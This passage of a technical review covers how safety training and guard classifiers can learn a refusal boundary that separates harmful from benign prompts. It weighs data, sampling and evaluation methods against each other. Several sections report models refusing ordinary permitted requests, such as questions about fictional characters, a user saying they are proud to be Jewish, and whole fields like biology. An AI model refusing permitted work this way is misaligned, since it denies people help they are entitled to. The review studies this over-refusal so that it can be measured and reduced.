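| Llama-3-8B, OpenThoughts | 98% → 100% | 97% → 100% | 17% → 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, OpenThoughts | 98% → 100% | 97% → 100% | 32% → 100% |

Models trained on Tulu-3 already handled harmful prompts safely, and the new data reduced over-refusal. After training on OpenThoughts, the models answered almost anything, and data containing only harmless prompts made them far safer. The cautious part of each answer probably taught them to notice unsafe readings of a prompt.

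But the scoring makes the improvement hard to interpret. Zhang, Xu and colleagues sort responses into refusals, full answers and safe partial answers, and they count a safe partial answer as a success for both harmful and benign prompts. A model that gave every prompt a safe partial answer would score 100% on both without telling them apart. Such a model might still be more useful than one that refuses, but its score would be little evidence of where its refusal boundary lies. The gains were also about twice as large on FalseReject's own test as on OR-Bench, and the FalseReject test prompts came from the same process as the training data.

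### Separating the classes before refusal training

Before refusal training, Lu and colleagues add a stage called Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), which pushes harmless look-alikes away from harmful prompts inside the model. DCR uses the look-alikes without any answers and separates the two groups as a whole, without matching individual prompts.

The method works at a middle layer, and the later layers stay frozen. Its Circle loss pulls together prompts from the same group and pushes apart prompts from different groups, pushing hardest on those that are most difficult to separate. Lu and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, this lowers an upper bound on K, their measure of how learning carries over between prompts. Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a lower K, but K also fell substantially when they measured it.

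The table compares ordinary refusal training, the same training with the look-alikes and their answers added, and DCR followed by ordinary refusal training. The values in each cell are in that order.

| Model | Safe XSTest prompts answered | PHTest benign prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73 / 75 / 98% | 75 / 75 / 86% | 72 / 77 / 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 / 74 / 93% | 80 / 83 / 91% | 95 / 95 / 94% |
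| Llama-3-8B | 79 / 84 / 93% | 85 / 85 / 90% | 93 / 91 / 91% |

PHTest is a fairer test of over-refusal than XSTest, which supplied the benign look-alike prompts used in training. Models trained with DCR still answer 5 to 11 percentage points more of the PHTest prompts than models given ordinary refusal training. The smallest model also became safer, so a looser refusal threshold can't fully explain its improvement.

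Because the two groups come from different datasets, DCR may learn to recognize the source of a prompt. But that wouldn't explain why K also fell between the look-alikes and harmful prompts from XSTest itself.

Llama-3-8B's drops on general-knowledge tests included one from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, a science test, and one from 56% to 51% on another science test. For the two larger models, a judge model preferred DCR's responses to those of the ordinary version only 46% of the time. With SCANS, a rival method that adjusts a model's internal activations as it runs, two of the three models answered slightly more hard OR-Bench prompts than with DCR, but they were less safe.

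### Cues that leak from one side

A pair is useful only if the difference between its two prompts is what makes one of them forbidden. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI, describes a guard trained on 1.26 million synthetic prompts, with a benign counterpart for every harmful subcategory. An early version of the training data included translations of only the harmful prompts. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and rated the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Astroware's researchers fixed this by translating the benign prompts too. They also apply the same role-play frames, encodings and formatting to harmful and benign prompts, so that none of these reveals the label.

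The smaller version of the guard wrongly flags 4.3% of benign prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven benchmarks. Those figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the pairs contribute. The synthetic prompts were also modeled on training prompts from several of these benchmarks, which may have made the tests easier.

Grammar can also reveal the label. In both examples that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the benign prompt is a question and the harmful one is a command. If this pattern is common in their data, a model could separate the pairs partly by grammar, and the new test pairs would not expose the shortcut because the same generator produced them. Swapping the forms would be a good test. The model should answer the command "Write a neutral summary of the refugee policy" and refuse a leading question meant to stir up hatred of border officers.

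The responses can also leak cues, as Kim and Kim found with stock refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues pasted neutral refusals from other prompts onto the 19.88% of prompts that had failed. When both versions used the same outside benign answers, the XSTest refusal rate was 25.2% with the pasted refusals and 15.2% without them. This fits Kim and Kim's finding, but the pasted version also trained on about 8,000 more harmful prompts, which could explain the increase.

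### Confusions that nobody listed

Written counterparts cover only the confusions someone thought of. For each harmful subcategory, *HaloGuard 1.0* lists the legitimate uses most likely to resemble it, such as fire investigation for arson. Each benign counterpart takes one of nine angles, including law, history, journalism and forensic work. A person who asks the nurse's question in plain words, with no sign of a profession, fits none of these angles well. A guard might also learn to treat scholarly framing as a sign of safety, which an attacker could imitate. Writing harmful prompts with educational pretexts too should reduce that risk.

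A large set of look-alikes can also be narrow. In the political study's set of harmless prompts with dangerous wording, three of the 18 types account for 62% of the prompts: words with two meanings, figures of speech, and violent verbs with harmless targets, as in "kill a process". Only 75 prompts ask about statistics. The filtering also adds a small bias, because it removed 157 prompts that WildGuard classified as harmful. Some of those may have been harmless prompts that WildGuard misclassified, and a model needs such examples to avoid the same mistake.

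A model's actual errors are a better guide to which benign prompts to write than a list made in advance. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found which harmless categories a guard was refusing too often, added them to the constitution and retrained the guard, which reduced false positives. FalseReject applies a similar check by keeping only prompts that a real model refused. But it uses only four models, so it can miss prompts that other models would wrongly refuse, and neither method finds errors on kinds of prompts nobody has tested.

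### Rules on which people disagree

Close pairs are hardest to write where people disagree about the rule. One harmful prompt in the political study is a request for a compelling argument that Pakistan's army should be permanently disbanded. Some annotators might call that propaganda, and others an ordinary debating exercise. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the boundary as the deployer's choice, and they didn't use independent annotators to measure agreement.

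If six of ten annotators would forbid a prompt, a single "forbidden" label hides the disagreement and teaches the model a firm refusal. If the dataset contains many similar prompts labeled by different annotators, a model that fits it will refuse about 60% of them, with no consistent reason for answering the rest. More pairs of the same kind won't help until someone makes the rule more precise.

This limits how close a benign counterpart should be. Sharma and colleagues left attack data from an automated system out of their later guards because its "benign" examples were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisier. FalseReject's answers show another way to handle ambiguous prompts, in which the model can help with the safe reading without deciding which reading the user meant.

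Disagreement also makes a guard's errors hard to count. Astroware's researchers reviewed harmful prompts that HaloGuard had apparently missed and concluded that most were labeling mistakes in the benchmarks. Some probably were, but for others the company's policy may differ from the benchmark's. Developers also disagree about which prompts a model should refuse. Human annotators had judged every prompt in FalseReject's test set safe to answer in a suitable context, yet GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both refused many of them. Claude refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused.

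## Choosing which prompts to label and train on

Besides writing new benign prompts, a developer can correct a skewed training set by reweighting existing prompts or choosing which logged requests reviewers label.

### Reweighting existing prompts

Thin benign data raises the learned odds of harm by a factor of p_N(x)/q(x), the ratio of a prompt's share of benign traffic to its share of the benign training set. Multiplying the loss on each benign prompt by the same ratio cancels the error. The ratio is called an importance weight:

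w(x) = p_N(x) / q(x)

In the running example, 4.08% of benign traffic has dangerous wording, compared with 0.1% of the generic instructions, or about 10 of 9,800. Giving each of those prompts a weight of about 41 makes them count as 400 prompts, which lowers the learned probability of harm from 91% to the correct 20%.

This works on average, but the estimate now depends on about ten prompts with dangerous wording. A random sample of instructions would usually contain between 4 and 16 of them, and the learned probability of harm would be 38% with 4 and 13% with 16. If only 0.01% of the instructions had dangerous wording, the weight would be 408 and the developer would expect about one such prompt. The learned probability would be correct with one prompt, but it would fall to 11% with two and rise to 100% with none, which has a 38% chance of happening.

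Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, measure this instability by the variance of the weights, which is the sum of p_N(x)²/q(x) over all x, minus 1. The variance is 1.6 in the first case and 16.6 in the second. They also simulated training points that were less spread out than the test points. Weighting worked well when the training points had 0.75 times the spread of the test points, but at 0.3 times the spread, the variance is infinite and the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points.

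Weights can't add variety either. If all ten prompts are about stopping computer processes, they will count as 400 prompts about computers, and none will resemble the nurse's question about morphine. When a kind of request is missing altogether, there is nothing to weight. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) handles this case by splitting a sample from the test distribution into the part that the training data covers and the part it doesn't. The method uses weighted training data for the covered part and trains directly on the uncovered part. In safety work, that would mean labeling some real traffic.

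Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a neural network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can separate the training classes. Roughly speaking, once the network gives every training label a probability near 1, every loss is close to zero, and multiplying a loss by 41 changes little. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a theoretical explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Refusal training often makes only a few passes through the data, so weights may still help there.

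### Asking where the candidate rules disagree

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples people label. In one version, it keeps every candidate rule that fits the labels so far and selects only requests on which those rules disagree. Suppose a policy forbids everything above an unknown danger score. If reviewers permit a request that scores 3 and forbid one that scores 8, only requests between 3 and 8 still need labels. With 10,000 requests sorted by score, 14 labels are enough to find the threshold if reviewers always label the middle request in the remaining range.

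In the running example, 500 randomly chosen requests would include about 25 with dangerous wording, 5 of them harmful. A developer who instead labeled only the 500 requests with that wording would find all 100 harmful ones and all 400 benign ones, but the labels would no longer represent the traffic. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct for this kind of skewed selection with importance weights.

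A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels, so its candidate rules would disagree nearly everywhere. Practical systems choose prompts by the model's scores instead. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose production data for an early moderation classifier. OpenAI combined random samples, samples with high scores for undesired content, and samples with scores close to 0.5.

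They compared this mixture with purely random sampling over three rounds, choosing about 2,000 of 500,000 production samples for labeling in each round. About 40% of the actively chosen samples contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%. The classifier also improved more in every category with the actively chosen samples than with the random ones.

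The random samples are still necessary, because harmful requests that look ordinary, such as the fraudster's email, may get scores near zero.

### A reviewer who only reports violations

Some reviewers report the violations they notice but never mark a prompt as harmless. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) analyzes a learner that gets its labels this way. It can ask about any request, but only harmful requests can get a label, and each does so with probability ω. Asking again after no answer doesn't help because the outcome for each request is fixed.

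Suppose ω is 0.5 and reviewers read all 500 requests with dangerous wording. They report 50, and 50 of the 450 they don't report are also harmful. Going unreported lowers the probability that a request is harmful only from 20% to 11%.

Reports can rule out only rules that are too permissive. To rule out rules that are too strict, the learner uses the class prior, π. When it knows π, the algorithm has four steps:

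1. Take a large unlabeled sample and discard every rule that refuses more than a share π of it, allowing a small margin.
2. Go through random requests and ask about those on which the remaining rules disagree.
3. After a report, discard every rule that permits the reported request. After silence, discard nothing.
4. Stop when the remaining rules disagree on at most a share ε of traffic, and use any one of them.

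The prior limits false refusals because a rule that refuses no more than a share π of traffic can't make more false refusals than misses. In the running example, a rule that refuses 200 requests and misses 10 harmful ones must also refuse 10 benign ones. As reports reduce the misses, the limit on false refusals falls too, without anyone labeling benign prompts.

Mansouri and colleagues prove that the number of questions is at most proportional to

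θ² · ln(1/ε) · [d · ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ω

Here d is the VC dimension and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The disagreement coefficient, θ, is the share of traffic on which a group of similar rules disagree, relative to how far those rules are from the true one. It is 2 for a threshold on a line, because rules that each differ from the true one on at most 1% of traffic can disagree on the 1% on either side of the true threshold, or 2% in total.

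If a reviewer gives both kinds of label, the corresponding bound has θ instead of θ² and no ω. The one-sided bound has an extra factor of θ because harmful requests may make up as little as 1/(4θ) of the region of disagreement, so most questions can go unanswered. Mansouri and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this extra factor.

If the learner doesn't know π, it starts with an upper limit of 100% and lowers it when reports from the region of disagreement are rarer than expected. It also has to estimate ω first, which adds a number of questions proportional to

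θ · [d · ln(θ/π) + ln(1/δ)] / (π² · ω)

At a prior of 2%, 1/π² is 2,500, so a reliable estimate of π from another source could save reviewers a lot of work.

However, the proof for the known-prior algorithm uses a sample of about 24 billion unlabeled requests to guarantee an error of 0.5% at 95% confidence, even for a single threshold. The constants are probably very loose, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much data to collect.

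The proof also assumes that one of the candidate rules is always right and that reviewers notice every kind of violation equally often, which selection bias makes unlikely. It further assumes that no request repeats. One random draw decides whether a request can be labeled, so if thousands of people paste the same jailbreak and that draw fails, the learner never gets a label for it.

The problem is much easier if reviewers can certify some prompts as harmless. A single "harmless" label rules out "refuse everything", whatever the class prior is, so it is worth asking reviewers to record the prompts they would clear as well as the violations they find.

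### Searching a model's internal representations

A developer can also use the model itself to find prompts near its refusal boundary. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* with a method called RASS. They had a language model write toxic prompts in seven languages and 12 categories, then rewrite each one into harmless prompts that sound alarming. A moderation step removed rewrites that were still toxic.

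RASS starts with 120 harmless prompts per language that several models commonly refused. It subtracts the target model's average internal representation of harmful prompts from its average for these harmless ones. The result is a steering vector that points from harmful prompts toward wrongly refused ones. RASS then ranks each new prompt by how closely its displacement from the harmful prompts matches that direction. This takes one pass through the model per prompt, without generating or judging a response.

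The ranking measures only direction, not distance, so a plainly harmless prompt far from the boundary could in principle also score well. The ranking worked very well for Llama 2 7B in English, where the model refused 61.3% of the selected prompts, compared with 6.0% of the whole pool. Llama 2 13B's refusal rate rose from 5.7% to 32.8% in English, but by at most six percentage points in each of the other six languages. Llama 4 Scout refused fewer than 1% of the English prompts in both the whole pool and the selected set.

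Finding these prompts worked much better than training on them. Pan and colleagues selected 2,400 prompts and used preference training, with GPT-4o's answer as the preferred response and the target model's own as the rejected one.

| Model and test | Before training | Random prompts | RASS prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, RASS benchmark | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2, hard OR-Bench prompts | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
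| Qwen2.5, RASS benchmark | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5, hard OR-Bench prompts | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% |

Training on RASS prompts reduced refusals by less than three percentage points, about twice the reduction from random prompts. The reduction may be small because Llama 2 already answered about two-thirds of the prompts in the RASS benchmark. If the training prompts were similar, most pairs contrasted two answers rather than an answer and a refusal. The paper concludes that the method preserves safety, but it reports no test on harmful prompts after training, so the small improvement could come from a looser threshold for refusing.

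### Training on the model's own failures

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) select prompts based on the model's own responses. They took 5,000 harmful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, sampled 64 responses to each and had three guard models vote on whether each response was harmful. The share of responses judged harmful measures how hard the prompt is for that model.

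The researchers excluded the 2,607 prompts to which Llama-3-8B-Instruct never gave a harmful response, because there were no failures to learn from, and the 5 to which it always gave one, because there was no safe response to imitate. They trained on the hardest half of the remaining 2,388 prompts, pairing each with one of the model's own safe responses.

They then repeated the training with an equal number of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, and compared the hardest half with a random half. The last column below gives d′, Gupta and Tanwisuth's measure of discriminability, calculated from the first two results columns with every failed jailbreak counted as a refusal.

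| Training data for Llama-3-8B | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Jailbreak-style benign prompts refused | Plain benign prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 1.1 |
| Hardest half and benign prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 1.7 |
| Random half and benign prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.9 |

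Adding benign prompts undid much of the damage from training on harmful ones alone. But no version separated the two kinds of jailbreak-style prompt better than the original model, so the lower attack rates came from the models refusing more readily. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B shows the same pattern, with a d′ of 1.9 before training and 1.4 after training on either mixture.

The choice of benign prompts may be part of the reason. Gupta and colleagues sampled four responses to each candidate prompt and kept the prompt if the model answered at least once, because they needed an answer to train on. This kept 91% of the prompts and dropped the 9% that the model refused all four times.

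The model refused 17.5% of all attempts. If every prompt had the same chance of refusal, only about one in 1,000 would fail all four attempts, but 9% did and were discarded. Refusals are therefore heavily concentrated in certain prompts, and the discarded prompts account for about half of all refusals. The model already answers the remaining prompts about 91% of the time.

The selection therefore favors harmful prompts that the model handles badly but excludes the benign prompts that it handles worst. If Llama-3-8B refuses the nurse's question every time, the question never enters the training set. FalseReject uses nearly the opposite filter, keeping only prompts that a model refused.

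Some of the discarded prompts may be harmful, and the filter can't separate those from the harmless ones. But 9% of the 3,000 sampled prompts is about 270, few enough for people to review. Another model could then write answers to the harmless ones.

### Small labeled sets and unlabeled traffic

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labeled examples of both classes and a larger unlabeled set. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) apply it to a small guard model in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*. In FixMatch, the simplest of their three methods, the guard labels a lightly altered version of each unlabeled prompt. If it is confident enough in that label, it learns to give the same label to a heavily altered version of the prompt.

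Ordinary paraphrasing can remove the harmful part of a prompt, so the researchers had uncensored language models replace suspicious phrases with others that keep the same intent. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for MultiMatch, their best method on WildGuardMix.

| Test set | 200 labels only | 200 labels and unlabeled data | 2,000 labels only | 2,000 labels and unlabeled data |
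|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| OpenAI moderation data | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.659 | 0.585 |

With 2,000 labels, the guard came close to the 0.870 it scored on WildGuardMix with all 77,013. But the unlabeled prompts were the rest of the WildGuardMix training set with their labels hidden, so they came from the same source as the test prompts. On OpenAI's data, which came from a different source, adding the unlabeled prompts made the guard trained on 2,000 labels worse.

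The labeled set was also half harmful, so a guard trained on it could overestimate harm in real traffic. In the running example, a guard trained on a balanced sample would give requests with dangerous wording a 92% probability of harm instead of 20%. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it would label all 500 such requests harmful and train on 400 false labels.

Markov and colleagues did use real traffic, adding 100,000 unlabeled production samples and training their classifier to represent public and production text in similar ways. The unlabeled data helped most before they had labeled production samples. With labels only from public data, it raised the AUPRC for detecting self-harm from 0.06 to 0.28. After they added synthetic examples and 60,000 labeled production samples, the score was 0.62 without the unlabeled data and 0.63 with it. For hateful content, the unlabeled data then lowered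 the score from 0.84 to 0.82.

### Costs and risks of each strategy

| Strategy | Labeling cost | What the developer needs in advance | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | No new labels | The share of each kind of request in benign traffic and in the training set | Over-refusal where benign examples are missing |
| Active learning with both labels | Hundreds or thousands of chosen requests | A model good enough to find uncertain cases | Missed harm that the model confidently considers safe |
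| Active learning from reports alone | More requests, because many questions get no answer | The class prior, or many extra questions to do without it | Over-refusal if the prior is too high, missed harm if it is too low |
| RASS | No human labels, but models must write and check the prompts | Access to the model's internal representations | Missed harm, because the added data only encourages answering |
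| Self-mined hardness | No new human labels, but about 330,000 sampled responses per model | Prompts already sorted into harmful and benign | Over-refusal of prompts that the model always refuses |
| Semi-supervised learning | 200 to 2,000 labels | Labels for both classes and unlabeled data that resembles traffic | Either error, because the guard trains on its own confident mistakes |

These studies mostly compare a strategy with random selection or no selection, so they don't show which strategy would work best with the same number of labels. With 500 labels for the log in the running example, a sensible split might be 400 for requests with dangerous wording and 100 for a random sample of the rest. The 400 would include about 320 benign prompts near the boundary, which are rare among generic instructions. The 100 might include harmful requests that look ordinary, but if such requests made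 up one in 1,000 of the rest, the sample would have about a 90% chance of containing none.

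## Measuring errors on both sides

A test set can be one-sided, just as a training set can. If it contains only harmful prompts, it measures only recall, so a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score. For example, the political model that López-Ávila and colleagues trained on refusals alone gave almost no unsafe responses but refused 74% of safe XSTest prompts. A model that answers everything would likewise pass a test set of only safe prompts.

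### Scoring a guard on unlabeled traffic

An unlabeled log supplies one more number, the share of all traffic that a guard refuses. That isn't enough to calculate precision, which also depends on the class prior, π. Lee and Liu (2003), in *Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Examples Using Weighted Logistic Regression*, found a score that avoids the problem. Let r be recall, p precision and q the share of traffic refused. The harmful requests that the guard refuses make up a share πr of traffic. They also make up a share pq, so the two are equal. Rearranging gives

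r²/q = p · r/π

Since π is the same for every guard on the same traffic, we can use r²/q to rank guards by precision times recall without knowing π.

Lee and Liu used the score to choose a setting for classifiers that sort newsgroup posts. With 70% of the positive posts hidden among the unlabeled ones, the chosen classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.659, compared with 0.675 for the best possible choices. An alternative criterion, which adds the share of labeled positives missed to the share of unlabeled posts flagged, led to an average of 0.619. On a representative log, using this alternative amounts to ranking guards by r − q.

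The two criteria can disagree about which guard is best. In the running example, suppose one missed harmful request does as much damage as ten needless refusals. The last column gives the total damage, counted in needless refusals.

| What the guard refuses | Recall | Traffic refused | r²/q | r − q | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests only | 50% | 1% | 25 | 0.49 | 1,000 |
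| Those, and everything with dangerous wording | 100% | 6% | 16.7 | 0.94 | 400 |
| Openly harmful requests, plus 90 of the 100 harmful and 40 of the 400 benign requests with dangerous wording | 95% | 2.3% | 39.2 | 0.93 | 140 |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 9,800 |

The recall-squared score ranks the first guard above the second, although the first misses half of the harmful requests. A guard with perfect recall would beat the first guard's score of 25 only if it refused less than 4% of traffic, which means fewer than two needless refusals for each additional harmful request caught. That trade-off may suit a search engine, where a missing result does little damage, but it is a poor choice where one missed request could be catastrophic.

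Ranking by r − q gives the same order as ranking by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. J gives the two classes equal weight, and benign requests are 49 times as common here, so a miss counts as much as 49 needless refusals. The second guard therefore scores slightly higher on J than the third, even though the third does less damage when a miss counts as much as ten needless refusals.

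A developer with a rough estimate of π can calculate both kinds of error directly, because misses make up π(1 − r) of traffic and needless refusals make up q − πr. With the errors weighted ten to one, the second guard does better than the first whenever π is above about 0.9%, so the estimate doesn't have to be precise.

*Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) shows that an estimate of the share of positives is enough to estimate any metric based on counts of correct and incorrect decisions. Errors in that estimate affect some metrics more than others. If the developer puts π at 1% instead of 2%, the second guard's estimated precision falls from 33% to 17%, but its estimated false-positive rate rises only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

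All of this requires the harmful test prompts to be a random sample of harmful traffic, as Bekker and Davis note in their survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018). Suppose instead that 95% of the test prompts are openly harmful. The first guard misses half of the harmful traffic, but its apparent recall would be 95% and its recall-squared score would rise to 90. The third guard would score only 43, and the first would look like the best of the four.

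### Comparing algorithms without labeled negatives

Researchers who compare positive-unlabeled algorithms often tune them on a validation set that includes labeled negatives, which real users of these methods don't have. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, that tunes 17 algorithms using only positive and unlabeled data.

One of their two selection measures is proxy accuracy:

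proxy accuracy = 2π · (share of positives flagged) + (share of unlabeled examples not flagged)

On average, this equals the true accuracy plus π, so it favors the same classifier as true accuracy. For the second guard in the table, whose true accuracy is 96%, it gives 0.04 + 0.94 = 0.98. But it has the same weakness as accuracy when the prior is low, because a guard that refuses nothing gets 1.00 and appears better.

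The other measure, proxy AUC, treats unlabeled examples as negatives and calculates how often a labeled positive scores higher than an unlabeled example. You can calculate it without knowing π. Positives hidden among the unlabeled examples pull the result toward 0.5, but they don't change how classifiers are expected to rank against each other. If π is 2%, a true AUROC of 0.95 would appear as 0.941.

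Unlike measures such as FPR@95, AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a classifier can rank examples well and still make bad decisions. On one task built from CIFAR-10 photographs, Wang and colleagues used proxy AUC to choose settings for an algorithm called P3MIX-E. The resulting classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 but an accuracy of only 50%, apparently because it flagged every image. Choosing settings by proxy accuracy instead gave an accuracy of 73%.

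Accuracy usually fell only slightly without labeled negatives. PUbN, another of the algorithms, reached 87.3% accuracy when the researchers used the true labels to choose and 86.5% when they used proxy accuracy. Holistic-PU, however, fell from 82% to 50%.

To correct the mismatch between one-sample data and two-sample methods, Wang and colleagues return the labeled examples to the unlabeled pool, both in training and when they calculate proxy accuracy. No algorithm was best on every dataset and metric. With the correction, Dist-PU had the highest accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 task (87%) but reached only 73% on the second, where the best algorithm reached 79%. An unbiased method from 2015, with the same correction, came within about a point of Dist-PU on the first task, which gives developers a reason to try simple methods first. But about half of the test images in these tasks were positive,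 so the results may not hold for traffic in which 2% of requests are harmful.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

Labeled benign prompts let a developer measure over-refusal directly, although the result depends heavily on where the prompts come from. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings, violent verbs with safe targets (such as killing weeds), and questions about historical events. To detect models that answer everything, it also includes 200 unsafe contrasts made through small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

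XSTest gives every prompt type equal weight, however common it is among real users, so its average doesn't estimate how often users get a needless refusal. Each type also has only 25 prompts, so a model that answers all of them could still refuse up to about 11% of similar prompts, at 95% confidence.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *OR-Bench* to get a much larger set. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote toxic prompts in ten categories and rewrote each one into five prompts meant to sound alarming but be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 benign prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that were each refused by at least three leading models. OR-Bench also has 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything.

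In a check against expert labels, the voting models wrongly passed 16% of toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewrites were toxic before the vote, 1.8% would be afterward. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,450 toxic prompts, more than the number of prompts in the hard subset. Leading models are also more likely to refuse a toxic prompt than a harmless one, so the hard subset probably contains a larger share of mislabeled prompts than the full set, and some of the "over-refusals" on it may be correct.

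Both benchmarks also get easier as models change. Cui and colleagues considered XSTest too simple in 2024 because Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of it. That model refused 38% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, but its successor, Llama-3.1-70B, refused 3%. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates new test questions instead. Models' results on its benign boundary questions had a weak negative correlation with their XSTest results (τ = −0.163), so a good XSTest score may be a poor predictor of how a model handles new borderline questions. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on SSP-Bench's safety questions but answered 78% to 84% of the benign ones.

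Across models, SSP-Bench's safety scores and over-refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.836, close to the 0.89 that Cui and colleagues found for 32 older models. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between unsafe output and over-refusal. The difference may come partly from how the studies define safety. Cui and colleagues count refusals of toxic prompts, and a model that refuses readily will refuse more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas count unsafe output, so a model can respond to a toxic prompt without refusing and still count as safe.

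### Failures that averages hide

In the running example, the guard refused every benign request with dangerous wording, even though its overall false-positive rate was 4.1%, and two-thirds of its refusals were wrong. GPT-4 showed a milder version of this pattern on XSTest in 2023. It fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts, or 6.4%, but 13 of those refusals were in response to the 25 privacy questions about fictional characters, such as "What is James Bond's social security number?"

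Current models refuse very little on average. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), ten frontier models refused 82 of 29,140 questions (0.28%), and the refusals were concentrated in questions on safety. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests. However, Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when tested on cybersecurity tasks in the company's coding tool, Claude Code, refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous version but also refused more benign ones.

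A low overall refusal rate can still hide very high refusal in one subject. When Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that requests went to a weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. These figures are compatible because they cover different kinds of prompt. Anthropic later loosened the biology block but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The average refusal rate across biology could therefore be low even if toxicologists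 saw little change.

Added defenses can cause the same problem. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests jailbreak defenses for diffusion language models. With two of them, Self-Reminder and RPO, models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding prompts on average, but refusals on XSTest rose by 8 and 16 percentage points.

The benign prompts that a model refuses can also concern particular groups of people. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of benign prompts in a test on hate speech, but 16.3% of the benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Measuring error rates separately for each topic and group would expose such failures, if each has enough test prompts.

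### Matched tests

Matched prompts can show whether a model responds to the risk in a request or only to its subject. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) gives a recent measure of refusals in biology. Its laboratory tasks require models to understand and change experimental procedures. Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models each refused none of 1,490 attempts, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. The benchmark doesn't match these tasks with dangerous versions, so the results can't show which models would recognize one.

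*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) does vary the danger. It has 47 sets of three protein-design prompts, and the prompts in each set share a task but have different target proteins. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin. The researchers used public databases and regulatory lists to label these targets benign, borderline and dual-use, respectively.

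Refusal rates for 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate but had the highest Youden's J (0.787), which means it was the best at refusing dual-use prompts while answering benign ones. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, which suggests that it refused more benign ones. Weidener and colleagues think that Anthropic's refusals come from its API rather than its models, because nearly all of them cited the same policy reason. The effect on users is the same either way, but a developer would need to know whether to retrain the model or the API's guard.

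A high J doesn't necessarily mean good judgment, because the label depends on the target protein and not on the user's purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote, so refusing to design one may be a mistake. The benchmark has only 15 separate prompts that every model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those.

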